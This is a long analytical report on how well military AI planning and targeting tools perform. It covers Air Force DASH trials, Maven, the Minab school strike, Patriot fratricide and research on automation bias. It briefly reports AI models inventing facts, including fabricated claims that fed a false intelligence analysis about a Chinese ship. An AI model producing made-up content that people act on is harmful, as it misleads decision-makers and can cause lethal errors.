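Checking matters because some of the software's courses of action were not viable, according to General Claude. *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, in The War Zone, reports his example of an infrared-guided weapon proposed for use in cloudy weather, when cloud can hide the heat it homes in on. Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, who commanded the host squadron, told DefenseScoop that some tools gave wrong answers because the Air Force had not supplied any weather data. A battle manager would consider the weather without being told to.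 When the software lacks that constraint, all ten plans can fail for the same reason.

The official release on DASH-2 was more favourable. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software was about as accurate as humans, and that a single adjustment to one tool would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

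This does not contradict General Claude, since the human plans contained errors too. But "on a par" does not give the error rate. If 30% of both sides' plans were invalid, the staff's three courses of action would include about one invalid plan on average, and the software's ten would include three. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 30% of those were invalid, each problem would have about 90 invalid solutions, and if 10% were, about 30.

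The higher figure is also an estimate of what the tool would have scored after a correction. Programmers can usually find a change that removes errors they have already seen. The Air Force would have to run the corrected version on new problems to learn whether the correction improved the tool in general.

### DASH-3

In DASH-3, held in September 2025, the software had to generate whole courses of action. The problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft after an attack on their base, investigating an unexplained electronic signal and protecting a disabled Navy ship. Six companies and one military team supplied tools, and the operators came from the United States, Canada and Britain.

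Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the operators'. Ohlund described the conditions in a follow-up interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*.

| | Operators | Best tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under one minute |
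| Viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% |
| Preparation | Read about 20 pages of documents | Its developers had cleaned and reformatted the same documents |
| Familiarity with the task | Mostly trained in air operations, but also had to use space, cyber and naval forces | Written for this task |
| Data | Unclassified substitutes for the data they normally use | The same substitutes |
| Pressure | Deliberately put under stress | Unaffected by stress |

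The organisers intended the problems to fall outside the operators' normal training. One enlisted airman had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Others were more senior, and Ohlund told SIGNAL Media, in *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, that the group had a good mix of experience. The 48% therefore describes neither beginners nor specialists working on familiar problems.

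The briefing covered everything from the commander's intent to the chance that each missile or jammer would defeat a given target. Operators often forgot or misremembered these details under pressure, while the best tools kept all of them. This advantage would also help in a war.

The cleaned data makes the comparison less equal. The company behind the best tool had put every spreadsheet into a consistent form and translated the written guidance for its software, so the 97% reflects both the tool and its developers' preparation. A wartime headquarters constantly receives new reports, many of them in the private formats that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found in use for air missions and resupply. To separate the two effects, the Air Force could give operators the cleaned data or give the tool a new, unprepared batch.

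The Air Force also reported only the best tool's score. Suppose it judged 30 plans from each of six tools, and each tool's true rate was 85%. The best score would then average about 93%, because at least one tool would usually score above its true rate by chance. If every tool's true rate were 48%, like the operators', the best score would average only about 60%. Luck could therefore explain a few points of the best tool's score but is unlikely to explain its whole lead over the operators. The best score is reasonable for a buyer to look at, since a buyer would choose that tool, but it does not show that AI planning tools in general beat people, because the other five could have scored above or below the operators.

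The simulation still did not include weather, so the people running the trial introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, the false or irrelevant output that language models sometimes produce. Even without hallucinations, a plan could fail because of something the briefing left out.

Ohlund did not consider any of the six companies' tools ready for operational use. In his team's model, an executable plan requires 13 steps, and generating courses of action is only one of them. If each step independently had a 97% chance of being right, all 13 would be right 67% of the time, unless staff corrected mistakes along the way.

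### MASH and the July 2026 trial

In May 2026, the Air Force linked the decisions from the first three trials. Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* describes the result, called MASH (Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). One tool proposed possible actions against a target. A second ranked the weapons for each action, and a third added the supporting forces, which in an airstrike might include refuelling aircraft and jammers. Different teams had written the tools, which exchanged data through software from the Air Force's research laboratory.

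Capt. Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one assignment the week before, but completed five or six in that time with the tools. Elizabeth Frost, who led the research laboratory's part in the trial, reported a marked rise in the number and quality of courses of action during the second week. The rise was relative to the first week, not to people working alone.

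The release does not include the share of plans that were viable. Two months after the trial, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was still under way and that early trends showed faster decisions (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*).

Results for the separate tools do not show how accurate the whole chain would be. If each of three tools were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, the whole chain would be right 73% of the time. The figure could be higher if a later tool rejected an earlier tool's mistakes. Mistakes could also be harder to spot at the end of the chain. An unsuitable weapon, for example, would by then have tankers, escorts and a timetable planned around it.

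The U.S. Air Force held a separate DASH trial in July, described in a September 2026 release. A member of the Space Force led a mixed crew, and the rules of engagement, which define when troops may use force, changed during the scenario. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no accuracy or viability figures for the trial. Ohlund said the trials were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. That makes them more realistic but harder to score, since two competent judges may disagree about whether a plan for such a problem is any good.

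### Plans judged viable and plans carried out

None of the accounts of DASH-3 defines "viable and tactically valid" or names the judges. The phrase seems to mean that the assigned forces could carry out the plan with the time, fuel and weapons they had, and that the plan made military sense. The reports on DASH-1 refer to "valid solutions" and those on DASH-2 to the "viability and validity" of recommendations. These terms may not mean the same thing, so the scores from different trials may not be comparable.

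A judge can spot a plan that breaks a limit in the briefing but will usually miss an error in the briefing itself. Suppose the briefing's spreadsheet gives a jammer an 80% chance of blinding a radar, and the real chance is 40%. A plan that relies on the jammer looks sound to a judge who uses the same spreadsheet, but in the field it leaves the aircraft exposed 60% of the time. A tool that follows its data more closely will also reproduce such errors more faithfully in its plans.

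Judges also have to predict how the enemy would respond and whether each unit would receive its orders and arrive on time. Carrying out the plan would test all of this at once, so a single success against an opponent free to choose its own actions provides evidence that approvals on paper cannot, however many there are.

Tests that execute a plan are expensive to repeat, and each result depends partly on luck. DARPA's RAID trials came closer to execution than DASH-3 did, because a simulation played out the decisions against human opponents. But 18 games were too few to establish whether RAID was better than the four-person staff. If it had been no better, it would still have won 11 or more games by luck 24% of the time.

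A British trial also measured outcomes and found no benefit. In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) asked ten people to protect a sensitive site in a simulation by commanding a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed response unit and an emergency vehicle. The easy version had five threats, which appeared one after another over ten minutes, and the hard version had 14, some at the same time.

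Each person played both versions twice, once with an assistant built on OpenAI's language models and once without. One model drew up an overall plan at the start, another suggested the next step as the situation changed, and a third answered questions. The researchers varied the order of the four runs between participants, so practice could not favour the assistant as it may have favoured the tools in DASH.

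The assistant's suggestions were credible, but they did not measurably improve response times or how the threats ended. Participants used it relatively little and found it distracting, especially when they were busy. It also sometimes invented facts or failed to follow rules in its instructions.

This trial is weak evidence against planning software in general. The participants worked for CAE, the company that built the assistant, and had no military experience. The models were older, the task was simple, and a trial with ten people can easily miss a moderate benefit. The trial still shows that software can give credible advice without improving the result, so ratings of the advice alone would have made the assistant look more useful than it was.

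### Thunderforge and other staff trials

Thunderforge, the planning prototype for the US commands in the Indo-Pacific and Europe, is meant for headquarters staffs much larger than the crews in DASH. The Indo-Pacific Command planned to use it in the second half of its yearly Pacific Sentry exercise, where headquarters staff face a simulated enemy, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025). That would give planners experience with the software, but the command did not announce that it would measure whether its plans improved.

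The most widely advertised figure comes from Scale AI, the company that leads the project. On a sponsored page, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, the company promises to cut strategic and operational planning time by 36%. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of the company's promotional material, reports more narrowly that planning teams finished mission analysis 36% faster, with results at least as good as those of control groups, in tests by a "leading defense research organization".

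Mission analysis is an early stage of planning. If it takes a quarter of all planning time, finishing it in 36% less time shortens the whole process by only 9%. A test with control groups would be a better design than DASH's before-and-after comparison, but neither page names the organisation, gives the number of teams or explains how quality was judged. Until someone publishes those details, the figure remains an unconfirmed claim, though one worth following up.

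Other trials give similarly incomplete evidence. Price and colleagues cite a NATO programme that found AI assistance made preparing air plans much more efficient, but this finding again concerns speed. The US Army tried a planner called COA-GPT at a large exercise in California in July 2026. The Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes its aims but gives no comparison with a human staff.

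In a trial on a military planning course, described in War on the Rocks, students used an AI tool mostly during mission analysis and less often later. Those who kept using it reported better answers in the later steps. They may have become more skilled with it, or the students who got poor answers may have stopped using it.

### Human plans as the baseline

In DASH-3, more than half of the human operators' courses of action failed even a review on paper. The operators had the same briefing as the software and knew that the Air Force was assessing them. This result counts against treating a human plan as the safe choice and asking only whether software introduces new errors.

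The conditions were hard on the human staffs, but in the first days of a war they could plausibly also face an unfamiliar problem with too much to read and too little time. Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in DASH-2, told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems, should the Air Force need them in a future conflict. Under such conditions, a commander who rejects the software's plan in favour of the staff's may be choosing the worse one.

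The operators produced first drafts in about 19 minutes, and a full headquarters would have specialists to correct them, so the result does not show that half of all military plans are unworkable. The fairest comparison is between the errors that remain after review. About 48% of the operators' plans were sound. If reviewers passed every sound plan and caught 80% of the flawed ones that people write, about 18% of the approved plans would still be flawed.

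Before its correction, the tool in DASH-2 was right 70% of the time. General Claude described the software's errors in that trial as subtle, and Breaking Defense notes that subtle errors take more expertise to correct. If reviewers caught only half of them, about 18% of the approved plans would again be flawed, and the tool's much better first drafts would have brought no gain in reliability. If the best tool in DASH-3 were still right 97% of the time outside the trial, fewer than 2% of approved plans would be flawed, even with reviewers catching only half the errors.

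DASH-3's figures compare people with a tool and don't cover people using one. Frost, the research laboratory's psychologist, told the Dayton Daily News, in *Air Force advances AI tools*, that human-machine teams will outperform any person or machine working alone. The Air Force has not published a comparable viability score for such a team. The gain is not guaranteed, because people may overrule good advice or accept bad advice too readily.

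Sometimes the scoring is based on the assumption that the human plan is right. Weist and Kepley (2026), in *Enhancing Mission Analysis*, describe a trial at the US Army's staff college in which a staff of 14 students took about five hours to complete a mission analysis. Two students who built a set of AI agents finished in two hours, including setup, which reduced the work from about 70 person-hours to four.

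Weist and Kepley rated the AI team's briefing as 60% equivalent to the human staff's, or 90% if they left out the slides that depended on maps and diagrams, which the agents could not draw. A rating of 100% meant an exact match. The AI briefing lacked a risk assessment because the students' instructions to the agents had not covered it properly. Weist and Kepley thought the agents' problem and mission statements were clearer than the staff's, but the scale measured only similarity, so greater clarity could not raise the rating. A briefing that copied the staff's, including any mistakes, would have scored 100%.

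## Planning and targeting systems in real wars

The DASH trials ended with plans on paper. In a war, troops carry out plans against a real enemy, but wars have produced little public evidence about planning software. Most AI systems that armies have used in combat help with targeting (choosing what to attack and with which weapon) rather than planning a whole campaign. Armies also keep most performance records secret, so public information comes largely from officials promoting a system and from leaks after something has gone wrong.

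Evidence about targeting is still relevant to planning. Military staff turn a list of targets into a plan by assigning weapons, aircraft and times to the targets, so errors in the list carry over into the plan.

### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, draws on more than 150 data inputs, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, a retelling of a Bloomberg investigation. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes staff planning strikes by clicking and dragging on a single screen. The system can suggest and rank targets and help choose munitions, while Anthropic's language model Claude summarises documents for it. Once a person approves a strike, the system automatically sends the target details and firing orders to artillery units.

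Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco trace the system's spread. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried it in August 2020, in an experiment that did not go especially well. By 2022, 20 people at the corps could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The system had 20,000 active users by 2025, and every American combatant command, the top level of military headquarters, had licences for it by early 2026.

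The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 measures labour, but not whether the smaller team chose targets as accurately. If a headquarters had to handle 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift, 2,000 people could spend 24 hours of staff time on each target, and 20 people about 14 minutes. That may be enough if the software does all the clerical work. A commander could keep 200 people and give each target more than two hours, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that fast software may lead commanders to underestimate how many people and how much time difficult judgements need.

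### Plans built without the data they need

Faster targeting can produce plans that the rest of the force cannot carry out. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that artillery units using Maven will run out of ammunition quickly unless resupply speeds up too. Once its reserves are gone, a battery that receives 240 shells a day and fires 20 at each target can attack 12 targets a day. If the software assigns it 36 a day, it cannot attack two-thirds of them, however well chosen they are.

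To stay within this limit, the software needs data on how many shells each unit has. Units report their stocks and their expected needs for the next 72 hours, but these reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Much of the other information a planner needs is in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

In an air-planning example from Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, a target requires four JASSM-ER cruise missiles, which only specially qualified crews may fire. The software finds a squadron with two available pilots and two F-35 fighters that can each carry two of the missiles. If the squadron records its pilots' qualifications only in its own files, the software cannot check whether these two may fire the weapon. If its model of the operation lacks this constraint and treats every available pilot as qualified, the software will produce a plan that looks complete but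 may be impossible to carry out.

American staffs plan each day's air missions over the preceding 72 hours. A problem in the plan becomes harder to fix the later someone discovers it.

| Hours before the missions start | What the staff has settled |
|---|---|
| 60 | The commander's objectives and priorities for the air campaign |
| 36 | The list of targets, in order of priority |
| 24 | Which aircraft and weapons will attack each target |
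| 12 | The full order, including times, routes, radio frequencies and refuelling |

If the order has already gone out when the squadron reports that its pilots are not qualified, the staff has less than 12 hours to find others. Taking pilots from another mission leaves that mission short, and tankers and escorts may have to move as well.

Spreadsheets also go out of date at different rates in different headquarters. If one headquarters moves a target to the no-strike list, another working from an old copy may still attack it.

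The Pentagon has been calling for better data sharing for 20 years. It now shares the locations of its units almost instantly, but has made much less progress in sharing data on ammunition stocks, truck drivers and pilots' qualifications. Units are often reluctant to hand over this data because others might misunderstand it or find mistakes in it. In January 2026, the defence secretary ordered every part of the department to make its data available.

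Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco based their findings on a close study of two planning processes and on their own experience of military headquarters. The planning tools they propose do not exist yet, so they could not measure how often missing data makes a plan fail.

### Patriot missiles in Iraq in 2003

The Patriot air-defence system is an older example of how a largely automatic system can fail in conditions it was not prepared for. It tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires interceptor missiles at those it identifies as threats. Like planning software, it depends on assumptions about the battle, although it does not draw up plans. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's performance during the invasion of Iraq.

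The United States and four allies deployed about 60 Patriot fire units, mainly to stop ballistic missiles. In 30 days of fighting, nine Iraqi missiles threatened the areas they defended. The crews fired at all nine, destroying eight and probably the ninth. Fox News reported that they also shot down two friendly fighters, one American and one British, killing three airmen. The system had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

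Nine of the 11 engagements were against missiles and two, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft, the rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the crews had made the same two mistakes, the rate would have been 0.2%. The system would have been no better at recognising friendly aircraft, but the mistakes would have seemed minor compared with stopping such a large attack.

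Patriot's procedures suited an attack of that size. The system ran largely automatically, and the army had trained its operators to trust the software, because a crew that stops to question every target may fire too late. In Iraq, however, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The Board estimated that Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With that many observations, an error rate of one in a million is enough to cause several shootdowns.

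This is distribution shift, but other faults contributed. The radio signals that identify friendly aircraft to Patriot units worked very poorly, as they had in many exercises. The units also had weak links to other radars that could have corrected a mistake. According to MIT Technology Review, the Board suggested that flawed intelligence had led commanders to deploy too many Patriots, which gave the system more chances to make a mistake.

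The Board recommended giving operators more control, which gives them time to notice an error when the sky is full of friendly aircraft. It also slows their response, and in a heavy missile attack they may not have time to spare. The Board expected Patriot to face both situations at once in future wars, so it also recommended better identification signals and safe corridors for returning aircraft, which help however quickly operators must respond.

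### Image recognition in unfamiliar conditions

Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI programme for military intelligence, introduced software that finds people and vehicles in images and video. In 2024, Bloomberg reported that the software was less accurate than human analysts at identifying tanks, and that its accuracy fell further in snow. The drop in snow is another example of distribution shift. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain that software trained on pictures taken in Europe or in winter may fail to find tanks in a desert. Software trained on sharp images may also fail if only blurred ones are available in combat.

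Such software usually attaches a confidence score to each identification, but a wrong identification can still get a high score. Suppose analysts save time by checking only identifications scored below 90%. This works in familiar terrain, where most errors have low scores. If the software is then used in a desert and labels water tanks as missile launchers with 95% confidence, nobody will check those labels. The staff would need to test the software on local images to find out that the rule no longer works.

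Correct recognition can also lead to a bad decision. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an American raid in October 2019 on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was trained on the compound. Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and blew off a third man's right arm. The survivor told the broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and has not released the results of a second review.

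The software correctly detected a vehicle, but it could not determine whether the people inside were a threat, which the commander needed to know. Better image recognition would not have solved this problem.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that civilian harm in Somalia rose after the United States began using AI for targeting there, and finds no evidence that the software reduced it. The rise alone does not show that AI was the cause, because the number of strikes or the rules for approving them may have changed in the same period. To show that the software made strikes safer, one would need evidence that harm would have risen more without it.

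### The pace of the Iran war

The largest use of Maven so far has been in the war with Iran. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, written by a US Air Force officer, reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war, has said AI cut some processes from hours or days to seconds.

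The overall average was about 340 targets a day, much lower than on the first day, when the staff could use lists prepared before the war. In CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*, retired admiral Mark Montgomery estimated that the military was processing about 1,000 potential targets a day and striking most of them. That pace cannot have lasted all 38 days, since it would have meant more than 19,000 targets, or over 500 a day.

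### The strike on the school at Minab

On the first day of the war, 28 February, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counted at least 157 people killed, most of them children. Iranian state media reported 182.

The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Data from the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building as a military target. A fence had separated the school from the base by 2016, and satellite images showed a sports field and walls painted blue and pink.

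American analysts had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the targeting database, according to NDTV. In a letter to the Pentagon, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cited reports that staff reviewed the site several more times in later years without updating that database.

Cohen reports for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the targeting system's databases warned senior commanders that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders bypassed the warnings because they were in a hurry to provide targets for the start of the war.

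Fewer specialists were available to catch the error. The Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, NDTV reports, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site, though the rules did not require them to. A United Nations investigation later found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

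If these reports are right, the plan failed because its data was out of date. The forces carried it out as written, but the target no longer served a military purpose. A more realistic simulation of the missile or of Iran's defences would not have revealed this. Another American system already held the correct information, so Minab is also an example of the data-access problem that keeps pilots' qualifications out of air plans.

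### What part AI played at Minab

Bloomberg's sources, more than two dozen current and former officials, blamed old data, haste and over-reliance on AI. NDTV reported that some military personnel expected Maven to identify outdated or inconsistent information, though it is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is "not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since reportedly changed the software so it can re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies.

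Earlier reports described a smaller role for AI. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources said the base had probably been on a list that people had compiled over decades, and that the military used AI mainly to find moving or unknown targets. Albergotti argues that more AI might have prevented the strike, since software can compare old and new satellite images and detect a new wall.

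These accounts are largely compatible. People created the incorrect record, and others may have let it through because they trusted Maven to check it. Bloomberg's investigation deserves more weight than reports from the first weeks because it appeared in September, when the military inquiry was nearly complete. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that none of the reporting shows an AI system deciding by itself to attack a school.

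Over-reliance and ignored warnings are harder to reconcile, because staff who assume a target is sound when no warning appears rely too much on the software, while commanders who override a warning rely on it too little. Both could have happened, with different people or in different systems, but they call for different remedies. Software that detects more inconsistencies would help the staff, but the commanders would need a rule that blocks a strike until someone has resolved the warning.

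Militaries made such errors long before they had AI. In 1999, old maps and poor analysis at the CIA led to an American airstrike that killed three people at the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, according to The New York Times. AI increases the number of targets a force can attack before it notices a fault. If one record in 100 is out of date and nobody rechecks any of them, a campaign that strikes 50 targets a day will hit a wrong site about every two days, and the staff can stop and review the list after the first one. A campaign that strikes 1,000 targets on its first day will hit about ten wrong sites before that review begins.

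### False intelligence about a Chinese ship

In another incident during the war, described by Walker (2026) in *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China*, a person wrote an intelligence analysis using false claims from an AI model. According to Wattan News Agency's summary of the case, the analysis led American officials to believe that a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Commanders had already moved forces to compel an inspection of the ship when the error was discovered.

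Nobody could have fixed this fault by updating an old record, as they could with stale data. Someone had to trace the claim back and find that there was no original report. A planner who received only the finished analysis would have had no reason to suspect it, because a person had written it. The public accounts rely on anonymous sources, and the claim that the incident nearly caused a war is one source's personal judgement.

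### Targets struck and the purpose of the war

The Iran war may also be an example of a misdirected plan. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat, argues that the military uses its targeting systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. The systems do not address whether striking more targets faster will win the war, and Feldstein thinks leaders confused striking more targets with winning. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. But in late November, Iran was still attacking American forces and the few tankers that used the Strait of Hormuz, much as players representing Iran had attacked shipping in American wargames.

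If Feldstein is right, this is an example of Goodhart's law. Up to a point, destroying missile launchers makes shipping safer, so the number of targets struck is a reasonable measure of progress. Once the most important targets are gone, the count can keep rising while the strait stays closed.

Cooper disagrees that the campaign fell short. According to The Washington Institute, he said it achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region. Both assessments could be correct if the military objectives were narrower than the political ones. In that case, the fault would lie with the leaders who chose the objectives. O'Connor also notes that American forces had overwhelming firepower in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan without winning decisively, so a mismatch between targets and purpose can occur without AI. Software that supplies targets quickly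 may make the mismatch easier to overlook, but one war is too little evidence to tell how much difference it made.

### Where AI tools seem to have helped

The most specific favourable claim comes from Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, who testified to a Senate committee in May 2026. Seck (2026), in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*, reports that a small team set up a tool on the first day of the war to warn drones and crewed aircraft of Iranian threats. The intelligence was top secret, so it had to be converted to a lower classification before crews could see it. People used to take 20 to 30 minutes to do this, but with the tool the warnings reached cockpits in two or three seconds. Conley said the command had data indicating that the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in 60 days.

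The claim is plausible because the delay matters. An aircraft flying at 600 km/h covers 200 km in 20 minutes and about 500 metres in three seconds. A warning that takes 20 minutes may arrive after the aircraft has flown past the missile battery or been hit by it. The tool also has a narrower job than a planner, because it passes on information about a threat that someone has already found and does not have to predict how a whole battle will unfold.

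By the time of the hearing, Iranian fire had brought down two American aircraft. That low number is consistent with Conley's claim, but earlier strikes on Iran's air defences could also explain it. To check the claim, an outsider would need the command's data and an estimate of how many aircraft Iran would have hit without the tool. Conley was also describing his own command's work, so his statement is useful but not independent.

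### Why the cause is hard to assign

Several things usually have to go wrong before a disaster like the Minab strike. The strike might not have happened if the 2019 note had reached the targeting database, if commanders had heeded the warnings, or if a specialist had looked at a recent photograph. If each failure was necessary, it makes little sense to assign the software a percentage of the blame. Investigators can still study which change would prevent the most errors in future, but they need data on many strikes to do so.

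Such data is scarce even inside the military. Cohen's sources said that analysts normally review all relevant intelligence after a notable strike, but that nobody had ordered such a review for Minab by early July. A US official told Cohen that a separate inquiry had replaced it. Central Command restricted access to the inquiry's interviews, although they might have helped commanders who were still choosing targets. Central Command received an initial report in April. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* described plans to withhold the findings until after the elections. O'Connor reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released them.

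The right remedy depends on details that remain unclear without the report. NDTV cites the New York Times as reporting that targeting officials used a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school. Such an image would date from about 2019, but commercial images from 2018 already showed a football pitch and painted walls. The officials may have had an older or less detailed image than reported, which newer images would solve, or they may have failed to recognise a school in a good image, which would require better analysis.

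Official inquiries also sometimes fail to establish what caused an incident. The Defense Science Board received briefings on the Army's and the Air Force's own investigations of the Patriot incidents, but often still lacked the data to determine the exact causes.

The cases that become public are also a biased sample. Journalists investigate a bombed school, but not a plan that a staff officer corrected because the pilots were not qualified, or the many targets that the software identified correctly. So nobody outside the military can calculate Maven's error rate or compare it with the rate for staffs that work without it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armies that do not assess the effects of their AI-assisted operations cannot make that comparison either.

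## Safeguards and the evidence that they work

Four safeguards could catch many of the failures described so far. People can review a plan before troops act on it, officials can approve each simulation only for a stated use, staffs can choose plans that do tolerably well under several models, and commanders can check that a plan's assumptions still hold while troops carry it out. Researchers have tested human review in experiments, but the evidence for the other three is mostly theory, demonstrations and users' accounts.

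### Human review

A reviewing officer can add a constraint the simulation leaves out, or notice that a plan serves the wrong purpose, but will often miss an error they share with the software. Automation bias weakens review further. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes how people can over-rely on an automated system even when evidence contradicts it.

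In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied over-reliance among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged from the shape of the wings and tail of a pictured aircraft whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Over-reliance followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

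In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten aircraft. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still being tested.

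In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer because of the advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, knowledge of AI, trust in AI and skill at the task.

The adjustment for skill matters because cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice, while the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing. People who recognise an aircraft have good reason to keep their answer. The gap remained after the adjustment, so skill probably does not explain all of it.

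Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. They conclude that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. However, these rejection rates may be inflated. They describe counting only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but the cadets' figures cover 516 trials, close to the 524 easy trials in which cadets would be expected to receive any AI advice. If the count includes trials where the AI agreed with the cadet, then a cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it would count as having rejected the advice. This problem doesn't affect the figures for wrong advice, since participants could switch to the AI's answer only if it differed from their first answer.

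Cadets switched almost twice as often when the researchers described the source as extensively tested (8.5% of the time, against 4.6%). This is sensible if the description is true, but a commander who wrongly tells a staff that a tool is well tested may make them question it less.

The experiment does not show why the cadets did better. The reason could be that West Point teaches its students about AI, that it selects them, or that they took part in 2025, three years after the public did. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military today. The task was far easier to check than a plan with hundreds of actions, because the evidence was in the picture. The experiment also did not test whether participants would notice a problem that the software had failed to point out, of the kind the staff in the Minab case may have missed.

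Human reviewers can rely too heavily on accurate software. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more over-reliance errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, cite evidence that users become more likely to accept a language model's wrong recommendation when the model makes up a justification for it. According to research cited by Kahn and colleagues, the most effective designs get users to check the output for themselves.

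### The time needed to check a plan

Independent checking takes time, and software can draft plans faster than people can properly check them. Suppose software drafts 60 strike plans an hour, one in ten of them flawed, and three officers review them. A proper check takes ten minutes and catches 80% of flawed plans, while a three-minute check catches 40%. The officers never reject a sound plan.

| How the officers spend the hour | Plans released | Flawed plans among them |
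|---|---|---|
| Check all 60 for three minutes each | 57.6 | 3.6 (6%) |
| Check 18 properly and release the rest unchecked | 58.6 | 4.6 (8%) |
| Check 18 properly and hold back the rest | 16.6 | 0.4 (2%) |

Only the third option removes most of the flawed plans, but it loses most of the software's speed. The headquarters would need ten officers to check all 60 plans properly. A staff planning a single operation has an easier task because it needs only one good plan and can concentrate on the few that score highest. Those plans are also the most likely to benefit from errors in the simulation, so the officers should find out why each one scores so well.

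A headquarters under pressure may abandon careful review. Probasco and colleagues cite a report that Israel used its targeting systems Lavender and Gospel with extensive oversight until October 2023, then stopped reviewing targets individually. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the outcome reflected the confidence level commanders were willing to accept. In either case, the policy for using the software affected how much protection human review provided.

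### Approving a model for a stated use

A reviewer with ten minutes cannot check the simulation behind a plan, so someone has to do that beforehand. The current American rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), an instruction that took effect in September 2024. It requires three steps:

- Verification checks that the program does what its designers intended, for example that it solves Lanchester's equations correctly.
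- Validation measures how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use, for example whether losses in this kind of battle follow those equations.
- Accreditation is the official decision that the model is acceptable for that use.

A program can pass verification and still fail validation, because correct arithmetic does not make an equation true of real battles.

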